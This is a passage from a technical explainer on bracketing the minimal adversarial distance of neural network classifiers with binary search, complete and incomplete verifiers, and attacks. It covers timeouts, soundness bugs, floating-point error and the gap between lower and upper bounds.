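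One remedy is to move the counterexample in a straight line towards the original input for as long as the label stays changed. This requires running the network a few times but no calls to the verifier. On the example network, the point (0.75, 0.1) moves back to (0.6, 0.08), where the margin is zero, and the upper end drops to 0.6. In general, the line doesn't cross the boundary at the point nearest the input, so the result is a better upper bound but not the distance itself.

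### A run on the example network

For the example network at (0, 0), the lowest margin within radius ε is 1.2 − 2ε, and a complete verifier returns "robust" whenever this is positive. The starting bracket is [0, 1]. Its upper end is valid because the network gives the point (1, 0) a margin of −0.8 and the label B. The precision is 1/64, or 0.015625, so the formula allows for six calls. In this run, each counterexample lies at the edge of its ball, so it moves the upper end to the radius of the query.

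| Call | Radius | Lowest margin | Answer | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Robust | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.3 | Counterexample (0.75, 0) | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.05 | Counterexample (0.625, 0) | [0.5, 0.625] |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.075 | Robust | [0.5625, 0.625] |
| 5 | 0.59375 | 0.0125 | Robust | [0.59375, 0.625] |
| 6 | 0.609375 | −0.01875 | Counterexample (0.609375, 0) | [0.59375, 0.609375] |

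The search returns a proved lower bound of 0.59375, an upper bound of 0.609375 and the input (0.609375, 0), which has label B. The true distance, 0.6, lies between the bounds. Their midpoint, about 0.602, can serve as a single estimate and is at most 1/128 from ε*, but unlike the lower bound, it has not been proved to be a safe radius.

### Why the last calls tend to be the hardest

The margins in the table shrink as the search approaches 0.6, which makes the late queries difficult. Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation both fail on this network from radius 0.4 upwards, so every "robust" answer in the table required splitting into cases. The closer the radius is to ε*, the tighter the bound must be. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the verifier may have to split many times to remove the remaining error.

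Just above ε*, the verifier has the opposite problem, because counterexamples exist but are rare. In the example network at radius 1, points labelled B fill 24% of the square ball, so a few random samples would probably hit one. These points fill 11% of the ball at radius 0.75 and only 0.8% at 0.609375. For an image, which has hundreds of coordinates instead of two, the share can be far smaller.

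A larger ball also slows the proof by itself, as the Reluplex timings on ACAS Xu showed. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found the same effect in networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. On one MNIST network, the mean solving time rose from 0.0004 seconds at radius 0.1 to 0.0021 at 0.2 and 0.0713 at 0.3, but on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist larger changes, it stayed nearly the same. As the radius increases toward ε*, the proof gets harder both because the ball grows and because the margin shrinks. Above ε*, the ball keeps growing, but counterexamples become easier to find.

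*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried 20 widely spaced radii for each pairing of ten MNIST images with three networks, then moved towards ε* from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query exceeded one hour. Of 798 queries, 474 timed out, many of them near ε*, where the answer changes from "robust" to "counterexample". That share overstates the difficulty for a modern verifier, because the procedure deliberately concentrated its queries near ε* and used a general-purpose mixed-integer solver that doesn't run attacks. On one of the networks, the solver found no counterexample, even though the radii went up to almost 0.4. Running an attack before each query would probably have settled many queries at large radii.

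### What to do with an unknown answer

A timeout gives no information about ε*, so neither end of the bracket should move. The simplest published search, by Liu and colleagues, lowers the upper end after any answer other than "robust", including a timeout. This is harmless for their purpose because they return only the lower end, which still moves only after a proof. With an incomplete verifier, or a complete one with a time limit, their upper end is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on ε*.

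Suppose that the verifier times out on the example network at every radius between 0.55 and 0.65. A search that treats "unknown" as "not robust" proceeds as follows:

- 0.5 is robust and 0.75 has a counterexample, as before.
- 0.625 times out, and the upper end drops to 0.625.
- 0.5625 times out, and the upper end drops to 0.5625.
- 0.53125 and 0.546875 are robust.

After six calls, the search stops with the interval [0.546875, 0.5625]. This interval has the required width and looks as good as the earlier result, but it doesn't contain the true distance of 0.6. Its lower end is a valid lower bound, but the only upper bound the run established is 0.75, the distance of the one counterexample it found.

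When a query times out, Elsaleh and colleagues leave both ends of the bracket where they are and try a different radius. After the midpoint, the search tries the points one quarter, three quarters, one eighth and seven eighths of the way up the bracket, and so on towards the ends, where queries should be easier. Any definite answer moves one end and sends the search back to the midpoint of the new bracket. With the same undecidable zone, this search reaches [0.547, 0.652] after ten calls. The bracket contains 0.6 and is almost as narrow as it can get, because the verifier can't decide radii between 0.55 and 0.65. However, five of the ten calls timed out, each using its entire time limit. The search also needs an overall time budget, because it may never reach the chosen precision.

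When a search timed out, Carlini and colleagues reported the smallest upper end it had found. This is a valid upper bound and comes with a real adversarial example, but the example is no longer provably close to minimal. Timeouts affected most searches on the ordinary network, where 38 of 90 finished in L∞ and only 6 of 90 in L1.

### How large the gaps are in practice

Bosman and colleagues keep track of these failures. They search a fixed list of radii and report the largest one proved robust below the first counterexample. They call the difference between that radius and the counterexample's radius the verification gap. When every query succeeds, the gap is one step of the list. If the true distance is 0.0035 and the list contains 0.003 and 0.005, the search reports 0.003. When queries between the two radii fail, the gap is wider, and the reported value underestimates the true distance.

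Such failures were uncommon for twelve fully connected MNIST networks. Of 2,301 network-image pairs, 61 (2.7%) ended with at least one failed query inside the gap. The list had 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and each query had a one-hour limit. The runs took about 8,100 hours of processor time in total, or three and a half hours per pair.

Networks that are harder to verify left many more gaps. The following figures are for test images and networks with ordinary training:

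| Network | Pairs with a failed query inside the gap | Pairs with no answer at any radius | Average gap | Step of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, "nn" (fully connected) | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, "relu_4_1024" (fully connected) | 19.4% | 0% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, "convSmall" (convolutional) | 76.3% | 0% | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 62.9% | 0% | 0.010 | 0.004 |
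| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 43.9% | 29.8% | 0.008 | 0.004 |

A gap of 0.012 on convSmall is tolerable because the average lower bound was 0.138. The CIFAR-10 network is a worse case because almost a third of its images got no answer. Its average gap leaves out those images, so the results look tighter than they were. Bosman and colleagues excluded this network from further analysis. For the last three networks in the table, they used α,β-CROWN on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory, so newer hardware would probably close some of the gaps.

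### Trying several radii at once

Ordinary binary search needs each answer before it can choose the next radius, so one slow query delays the whole search. Bosman and colleagues therefore use k-binary search, which checks k radii in parallel. They adapted it from work by Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro on searching when answers arrive late or not at all.

The k radii cut the bracket into k + 1 equal parts. With k = 2 and a bracket of [0, 1], the search tests 1/3 and 2/3. On the example network, 1/3 is robust and 2/3 has a counterexample, so the bracket shrinks to a third of its width in one round. Reaching a width of 1/64 or less takes four rounds and eight queries, compared with six rounds and six queries for ordinary bisection. With k = 7, it takes two rounds and fourteen queries. Using more processors therefore reduces the waiting time but increases the total number of queries.

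The search can avoid some of the extra work by cancelling queries that are still running. If a radius is robust, it cancels those at smaller radii, and if a radius has a counterexample, it cancels those at larger radii. Each round's result depends only on the largest robust radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample.

Bosman and colleagues tested the method with five values of k on 1,147 pairs, each made up of an MNIST training image and one of the twelve networks. Each query ran on its own processor core.

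| k | Average queries per pair | Average wall-clock time (s) | Average processor time (s) | Timeouts | Memory failures | Cancelled queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 9,781 | 10,162 | 119 | 5,643 | 206 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 6,717 | 12,750 | 191 | 131 | 1,961 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 5,574 | 19,582 | 1,228 | 140 | 6,499 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 4,433 | 27,234 | 1,677 | 86 | 15,949 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 5,878 | 15,657 | 217 | 205 | 12,398 |

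Every value of k eventually produced the same lower bounds. The fastest setting, k = 8, cut the average wait from 2.7 hours to 1.2 but used 2.7 times as much processor time as k = 1. Nearly half of its queries were cancelled. Across all settings, 3,432 of the 107,495 queries timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory.

Bosman and colleagues recommend k = 2 to minimise the number of queries. The evidence is weak, because 39% of the queries at k = 1 ran out of memory. Without those failures, k = 1 would have averaged about 7.8 queries per pair, just under the theoretical maximum of 8 for a list of 200 radii. The apparent advantage of k = 2 may therefore come from whatever caused the memory failures and not from the search strategy. The slowdown at k = 16 is hard to explain. Bosman and colleagues point out that more parallel queries leave less memory for each, but less than 1% of the queries at k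 = 16 ran out of memory.

The best k also depends on the workload. A larger k gives the distance of a single image sooner. With a thousand images, running an ordinary search for each in parallel can keep every core busy, and then processor time matters more than the wait for any one image. In the test, k = 1 used the least processor time, even with its memory failures.

Parallel search was also impractical with verifiers that run on GPUs. Bosman and colleagues had no reliable way to cancel a running query on a GPU, and without cancellation the method loses much of its benefit. They went back to checking one radius at a time for those verifiers.

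ADA's software is available as a Python package, *VERONA*, in which one component chooses the radii and another answers the queries. The package includes attacks, and a plugin called auto-verify adds complete verifiers. Because the components are interchangeable, a user can run the binary search with an attack instead of a verifier. According to ADA's documentation, the attack component returns UNSAT, the code for "robust", whenever the attack fails. A search that uses this component still finds real counterexamples, so the upper end of its interval is valid, but the lower end is only the largest radius at which the attack failed.

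## The assumptions behind the estimate

The search ends with a radius L for which the verifier returned "robust" and a stored input at distance U with a different label. The true distance ε* lies between L and U only if the "robust" result is correct, it also holds for every smaller radius, and the stored input really has a different label.

The queries must also have used the right network, the right measure of perturbation size and the right set of inputs. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the resulting bracket usually still looks normal.

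### Nested perturbation sets

Balls are nested, meaning that each one contains all the smaller ones. The sets of inputs for other kinds of change need not be.

Suppose that each query brightens an image by exactly t, and that the label changes only for t between 0.3 and 0.4. A query at 0.5 returns "same label", so the search discards everything below 0.5, including the interval where the label changes. Every later query also returns "same label", and the lower bound rises to the top of the range. If the label also changed above 0.9, the search would instead converge on 0.9, three times the true distance. Every query result is correct in both cases, and the error comes from assuming that if one shift leaves the label unchanged, all smaller shifts do too.

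Asking the verifier about all shifts up to t fixes this. The query at 0.5 then includes the shift of 0.35, so the verifier returns a counterexample and the search converges on 0.3.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, define three sets in this way for a prototype Airbus network:

- Noise is the L∞ ball of radius ε.
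- Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, for all b between −β and β.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by a factor c, for all c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

All three are nested. With a binary search over nine values of the contrast parameter γ, the researchers deduced 62% of the answers without calling the verifier. When noise and brightness vary together, no single number describes the distance. Nestedness still helps, because each row and column of a grid of ε and β values switches from "robust" to "counterexample" at most once. An algorithm that follows the staircase-shaped border between the two regions deduced 59% of the answers.

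Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. Only the size of this difference is informative, because its direction was certain in advance. Brightening an image by b is one of the changes in the L∞ ball of radius b, so the noise distance can never exceed the brightness distance.

Rotation is harder to encode. The sets of rotations up to an angle θ are nested as θ grows, but a pixel's value does not depend linearly on the angle, and most verifiers need linear constraints. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, covers a camera that turns or moves by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues describe each query as a box bounded by the lowest and highest values each pixel takes over the camera's movement. Widening the range of angles never narrows these bounds, so exact boxes are nested.

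The box also contains images that no rotation produces, because it lets every pixel vary independently. A "robust" answer for the whole box covers the real rotations, but a counterexample in the box may not be a rotated image. The lower end of the bracket is therefore valid for rotation, but the upper end requires an actual angle at which the label changes. If the pixel limits come from only a sample of angles, the box may miss some rotated images, and then even the lower end is unproven.

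### False "robust" answers

The lower end of the bracket is correct only if the verifier is sound. The search can't correct a false "robust" result, because it never goes back to smaller radii. Suppose a bug makes the verifier return "robust" at 0.625 on the example network, where the true distance from (0, 0) is 0.6. The bracket becomes [0.625, 0.75]. The next three queries correctly return counterexamples, and the search stops at [0.625, 0.640625], which has the required width but excludes the true distance.

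One test that takes little compute and would expose this particular error is to move the last counterexample, (0.640625, 0), in a straight line towards the original input. Its label is still changed at (0.6, 0), which is inside a ball that the verifier reported as robust. Another test is to run a strong attack inside the ball of radius L. Passing either test doesn't prove that the answer was correct.

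Researchers have found such bugs in leading verifiers. The right answer to a hard query is usually unknown, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks, and a verifier that answers "robust" on any of them is wrong.

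Three of the four verifiers tested returned false results: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned none, although neither could process the vision transformers. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned "robust" all nine times when they split on ReLU phases. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to auto_LiRPA, a library that both programs use to compute bounds. The library treated the windows in an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small patch of an image with its mean, as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, though its developers suspected the connection to an external solver.

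If you run a second verifier as a check, its agreement with the first is much weaker evidence when both compute their bounds with the shared library.

The annual competition included a version of the benchmark in 2025. Every query in it has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat a "robust" answer as a likely bug. However, a verifier that always answers "unknown" also passes this test. In the main track of 2026, five of the thirteen verifiers had no results counted as incorrect, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These totals include reported counterexamples that were missing or invalid, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

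### Proofs that a separate program can check

When a verifier answers "robust", it can also supply evidence that a much simpler program can check. This evidence usually comes from Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a plain contradiction. The weights serve as the proof.

In the example network at radius 0.5, the margin is 1.2 − 2x1 when both hidden units are active. A counterexample needs 1.2 − 2x1 ≤ 0, and the ball requires x1 ≤ 0.5. Adding the first constraint to twice the second gives 1.2 ≤ 1.0, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. To confirm this, the checker needs only the constraint weights 1 and 2 and some arithmetic. A branch-and-bound proof needs one such set of weights for every finished part of the search.

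The checker must itself be reliable. Marabou produces these proofs, but its built-in checker is written in C++ and computes with rounded numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaces it with a checker written in Imandra, a functional programming language in which the checker itself can be formally proved sound.

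Proofs can also be large and slow to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks them by deleting intermediate results not used to derive the final contradiction. Some verifiers save time by analysing a simplified network in place of the original. For these, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts, one that the simplified network is robust and one that its robustness carries over to the original.

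Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to particular verifiers, so it can't test the others. A checked proof also covers only the mathematical description of the network, not how a computer runs it.

### Checking the counterexample and the starting point

The upper end of the bracket needs less trust because the user can check the stored input directly, though rounding complicates this check. Earlier competitions let a counterexample violate the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because an input slightly outside the ball could count as a counterexample. One verifier could then correctly prove robustness while another returned an accepted counterexample.

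Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers still accept an output that misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, but they don't use such an output as evidence against another verifier's "robust" answer.

A binary search can apply the same rule and treat a near miss as "unknown". The output tolerance affects the distance more when the margin falls slowly. In the example network, the margin falls by 2 per unit of radius, so an error of 0.0001 in the margin shifts the distance by 0.00005. If the margin fell by only 0.01 per unit, the same error would shift the distance by 0.01, ten times the usual search precision of 0.001.

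The starting upper end needs the same check, which Liu and colleagues' search omits. If the verifier returns "robust" at the starting radius too, the search can either report only a lower bound or try a larger radius.

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in L∞ distance, so a radius of 1 is a large enough upper end for the binary search if the network labels at least one image differently from the original. If no allowed input gets a different label, ε* is infinite and the search has no valid upper end.

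### The verified network and the deployed network

Verifiers usually model networks in real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. Each operation is rounded, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gives 1.

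Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that a network computed with exact arithmetic and the same network run on a particular machine are different mathematical objects. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same input can produce several outputs, and a guarantee would have to cover all of them. They prove that a method can correctly bound the exact output and still fail to bound the output that the machine computes. Greater precision in the verifier doesn't help, because it would only make the analysis of the exact network more accurate.

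These failures occur in ordinary trained networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of images until the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues could only just prove robustness, then found inputs inside the ball that the running network labelled differently. Rounding errors varied between implementations of the same network, so each implementation needed its own search.

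How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that limits how fast the margin can change and calls an input robust if its margin is large enough for the given L2 radius. The certifier computes exactly, and its program carries a formal proof of correctness. Murray still found false "robust" answers, at radii that depended on the number format of the running network:

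| Format of the running network | Radii of the false answers |
|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the standard radii for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false answers in single precision.

Murray's certifier underestimates robustness, which leaves some slack to absorb rounding errors. A binary search with a complete verifier leaves much less, because it moves towards the radius where the margin is zero, but the remaining slack is still large compared with single-precision errors. In the run on the example network, the last "robust" answer came at a margin of 0.0125, roughly a hundred thousand times the rounding error of a single-precision number near 1. For an ordinary network in single precision, rounding should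 therefore shift ε* by far less than the search's precision of 0.001, whereas in half precision the shift is similar in size to the search's precision.

Rounding errors matter more if someone else supplied the network, because a person who controls the weights can make the errors large without much effect on accuracy. After Murray did this to three networks, the certifier gave false answers at the standard radii for 0.25% of the certified MNIST images, 2.5% for Fashion-MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. Murray's search could miss cases, so the true shares may be higher. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly in a chosen computing environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong answers about them. A "robust" answer about an untrusted network is therefore weak evidence, even from a verifier without bugs.

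One defence, used by Murray, is to compute a limit on the rounding error over the whole ball and answer "robust" only if the margin exceeds what the exact calculation requires by at least that limit. This lowers verified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks, though more on CIFAR-10. Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that existing software verifiers were inconclusive on most such problems and wrong on about 3%. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with whole numbers instead of floating point.

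Rounding is much less of a problem for the upper end, because the user can run the stored input on the deployed hardware and software and check whether the label changes. If the output varies between runs, or the system adds random noise on purpose, the user first has to decide what counts as a change, such as a different majority label over many runs.

Preprocessing can cause larger errors than rounding. Many systems divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 at the network's input corresponds to 0.025 in the original pixel values.

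Resizing has a similar effect. The Airbus images measure 224 by 224 pixels and are resized to 32 by 32 for the network. If resizing averages each block of 7 by 7 pixels, the smallest L2 change that reproduces a change to one resized pixel applies the same change to all 49 original pixels. The L2 distance on the original image is then at least seven times the distance at the network's input. Adding the preprocessing to the verified model as extra layers avoids the need to convert between these distances, if the verifier supports the operations.

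### The norm and the range of inputs

A search can compute the distance correctly in a norm that doesn't suit the application. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in L∞ and 2.8 in L2. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both, so which change is smaller depends on the norm.

An L∞ distance gives only loose bounds on the L2 distance. The L2 size of a change to 784 pixels can be anywhere from 1 to 28 times its L∞ size, so an L∞ distance of 0.05 means only that the L2 distance is between 0.05 and 1.4.

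For some data, no simple norm fits. A text benchmark in the 2026 competition represents each sentence as 30 numbers and encloses a sentence and its rewordings in a box. The box has no radius, so a search over size would first need a rule for growing it. Most points inside the box also don't correspond to any sentence that anyone wrote.

The allowed range of inputs also affects the distance. If the verifier excludes invalid images, as Tjeng and colleagues' verifier does, the restricted sets are still nested and the search works as before. Excluding impossible inputs can raise ε* but never lower it. In the example network, suppose x1 cannot exceed 0.5. The nearest changes, at x1 = 0.6, are then impossible, and ε* from (0, 0) rises from 0.6 to 0.7, reached at (0.5, 0.7). A search that ignores the limit returns a lower bound that is valid but too low, and a counterexample that cannot occur.

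Stored images add another restriction, because an 8-bit pixel can take only 256 values. A verifier that treats pixels as continuous may return a counterexample that can't be stored exactly, and rounding it to the nearest stored values may restore the original label. In the example network, if both coordinates must be multiples of 0.25, the continuous counterexample (0.6, 0) rounds to (0.5, 0), which has label A. The nearest grid point with label B is 0.75 away.

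The continuous distance is a valid lower bound for stored images, but an upper bound is valid only if the counterexample is itself a stored image. This distinction matters only when the system reads stored images, since measurements such as those in Murray's particle-physics dataset aren't restricted to a fixed grid of values.

### What a correct distance leaves out

Even an exact ε* describes only one input and the worst direction from it. From (0, 0) in the example network, the L∞ distance is 0.6 because the label changes when x1 reaches 0.6. In the opposite direction, x1 can decrease without limit and the label stays A, as long as x2 stays between −0.6 and 0.6.

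*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, replaces the ball with a box that has separate upper and lower limits for each coordinate, and enlarges it as far as a verifier allows. A binary search over one number can't set all these limits, so they use the inputs with the smallest margins to decide which limits to move. Their boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods, but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

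The minimal adversarial distance doesn't give the probability that ordinary noise changes the label. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) defines robustness to natural noise as the probability that the label stays the same when realistic errors affect the input. Scher and Trügler argue that two inputs equally far from the boundary can differ in this probability, because the boundary may curve around one input and away from the other.

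Three small classifiers illustrate the argument. Each assigns label A to the point (0, 0), and the nearest label change is 0.6 away in L1, L2 and L∞ distance. The noise adds an independent, uniform random number between −1 and 1 to each coordinate.

| Classifier | Margin | Distance from (0, 0) | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 1.2 − h1 − h2 | 0.6 | 24% |
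| Flat boundary | 0.6 − x1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Narrow wedge | 0.6 − x1 + 4\|x2\| | 0.6 | 1% |

If the noise never exceeded 0.5 in either coordinate, the chance would be zero for all three, as ε* guarantees. If the noise can leave the ball, the chance can't be determined from the distance alone.

The direction of the noise matters too. With the flat boundary, noise that affects only x2 never changes the label, while noise that affects only x1 still changes it 20% of the time. Scher and Trügler point out that this problem arises even for linear classifiers when different inputs have different kinds of noise. If every input has the same noise, a linear classifier's distances rank its inputs correctly.

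In high dimensions, random noise can be far larger than ε* and still rarely change the label. For example, if an input to a linear classifier of 784-pixel images is at L2 distance 0.6 from the boundary, ε* is 0.6. Independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 per pixel has a typical L2 size of 5.6, more than nine times ε*. But the label changes only if the noise moves the input at least 0.6 toward the boundary. The noise in that direction has standard deviation 0.2, so this happens about once in 740 tries.

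Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on data. They trained a random forest on measurements of iris flowers and a neural network on radar signals from the ionosphere, then made 10,000 noisy copies of each test input. The two measures ranked the inputs somewhat differently, and their agreement depended on the strength of the noise. At least the neural network's distances came from an attack, which can overestimate them, so the comparison isn't a clean test of ε*. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the distances, although the wedge example shows that exact distances would not remove all of it.

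With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most half a percentage point, whatever the number of features. Scher and Trügler expect sampling to fail for inputs with many features because no realistic number of samples could cover the space, but estimating a probability doesn't require covering it. Very small probabilities are harder to estimate. If none of the 10,000 samples changes the label, we can conclude only that the probability is probably below about 0.03%. The samples also have to resemble the errors that occur in use, and Scher and Trügler leave it to experts on each application to describe those errors.

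## Lower and upper bounds when exact verification is too slow

Computing a single distance with a complete verifier can take hours. The searches of Bosman and colleagues on small MNIST networks averaged three and a half hours of processor time per image. An incomplete verifier that only computes bounds, such as interval bounds or plain CROWN, is much faster. Binary search runs the same way with it, but the result means something different because such a verifier can only prove robustness or fail to prove it, and never returns a counterexample.

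### The certified radius

For the example network at (0, 0), interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least 1.2 − 4ε. A binary search starting from [0, 1] therefore proves robustness at ε = 0.25, 0.28125 and 0.296875, fails to prove it at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and stops at the bracket [0.296875, 0.3125].

The lower end of the bracket is a proved lower bound on ε*. The upper end is the smallest tested radius at which the proof failed. It is not an upper bound on ε*, since the true distance, 0.6, is almost twice as large. The bracket encloses 0.3, the largest radius that interval bounds can certify for this input. More verifier calls would locate 0.3 more precisely but would not move the bracket closer to 0.6.

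The upper end is still useful for comparing verifiers. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), which compares interval bounds with CROWN and its relatives, uses it as an upper bound on the certified radius. The search covers radii from 10⁻¹² to 100, so it halves the bracket on a logarithmic scale. After one trial at 10⁻⁶ and eight halvings, the two ends differ by at most 7.5%. Ordinary bisection from 100 would need about thirty verifier calls to locate a radius near 10⁻⁶ with the same precision. If a search runs out of time or memory, the study keeps the last proved radius and marks it as censored, meaning the method's real limit may be higher.

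An incomplete verifier can also fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one. CROWN, for instance, chooses the slopes of its lines according to the limits on each unit, which change with the radius. The search may therefore report a lower bound that is valid but smaller than the largest radius the verifier could have proved.

### Upper bounds from attacks

An upper bound on ε* requires an actual input with a different label, so the attack needs a separate search over radii. A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The search tries a smaller radius if PGD finds a label-changing input and a larger one if it doesn't.

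The example network shows why a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. In the left quarter of the square around (0, 0), where x1 is below −|x2|, both hidden units are inactive and the margin is constant, so an attack that starts there never moves. From almost any other start, an attack with enough steps reaches a point with the lowest margin in the ball. PGD with one random start therefore fails a quarter of the time at every radius, even at radius 1, where 24% of the square has label B. Ten random starts would all fail only about once in a million tries.

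Suppose the attack fails at 0.75 because of an unlucky start and succeeds at every later radius. The search then ends at [0.75, 0.765625]. The following table compares this with other searches from [0, 1]:

| Method inside the search | Final interval | What the search establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | [0.59375, 0.609375] | Both ends |
| Triangle relaxation | [0.390625, 0.40625] | Lower end only |
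| Interval bounds | [0.296875, 0.3125] | Lower end only |
| Attack that never misses | [0.59375, 0.609375] | Upper end only |
| Attack that misses at 0.75 | [0.75, 0.765625] | Upper end only |

The attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists produces the same interval as the complete verifier, but its output does not show that the lower end is correct. The triangle relaxation's lower end and this attack's upper end together place ε* between 0.39 and 0.61 without any complete verification.

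Running both searches also provides a check, because a certified radius that exceeds the distance of a real counterexample is wrong. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies this check to models that predict a number instead of a label. Its certified radii never exceeded the radii found by an attack, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the certificates are sound. Passing the check does not prove they are sound, because if the certified radii are far below the attack's, a faulty certificate could be much too large and still pass.

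### How large the gap was in 2019

Salman and colleagues measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the L∞ norm and ten test images per dataset. They used PGD for the upper bounds. For the lower bounds, they compared a fast greedy method, which needs no linear programming solver, with the tightest bound available from relaxing each layer separately. Computing the tightest bound requires solving linear programs to bound every hidden unit, then more to bound the final margin. In total, their experiments required around 100 million linear programs and more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a thousand machines.

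| Network | Training | Greedy lower bound | Tightest lower bound | Upper bound from PGD | Upper ÷ tightest lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 units | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
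| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

These are averages over the ten images. Salman and colleagues summarise the gaps by their medians. On MNIST, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. The linear programs took more computation but closed little of the gap left by the greedy method.

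The search was too coarse to measure small improvements precisely. It stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy bound to save time, and for the MNIST network with certified training, the tightest bound was exactly 5% above the greedy one. A finer search might have found a somewhat larger gain, but not one large enough to close the gap.

Distances alone don't show whether the lower bounds were too low or PGD's upper bounds too high. A second experiment partly separates the two. It measured robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. For two small MNIST networks with certified training, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues finished on every image, which gave the exact answer. Both networks had the same architecture, but Salman and colleagues trained and tested one at radius 0.1 and the other at radius 0.2:

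- At radius 0.1, the robust error was 14.5%. PGD found 13.4%, and the tightest linear programs could rule out counterexamples only down to 17.2%.
- At radius 0.2, it was 36.3%. PGD found 33.9%, and the linear programs gave 37.5%.

The linear programs were farther off for the network trained at 0.1, and PGD was farther off for the one trained at 0.2. For the same architecture with ordinary training, most of the known error came from the relaxation. At radius 0.03, the linear programs left 65.7% of images unproved, and the mixed-integer verifier left 48.7% unproved when given an hour per image.

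Salman and colleagues suggested branch and bound as one way past this barrier, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use it. Splitting the problem into more cases can bring the lower bound arbitrarily close to ε*, so the remaining gap depends on how long the verifier runs.

The gaps were much smaller in later measurements on some networks. When Bosman and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the convolutional MNIST network "convSmall", the upper bounds were on average only about 1.1 times the lower bounds. The networks and images differ from those used in 2019, so the comparison isn't controlled. The small gaps also don't extend to every network, since many queries on their CIFAR-10 network went unanswered.

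### Certified radii for transformers

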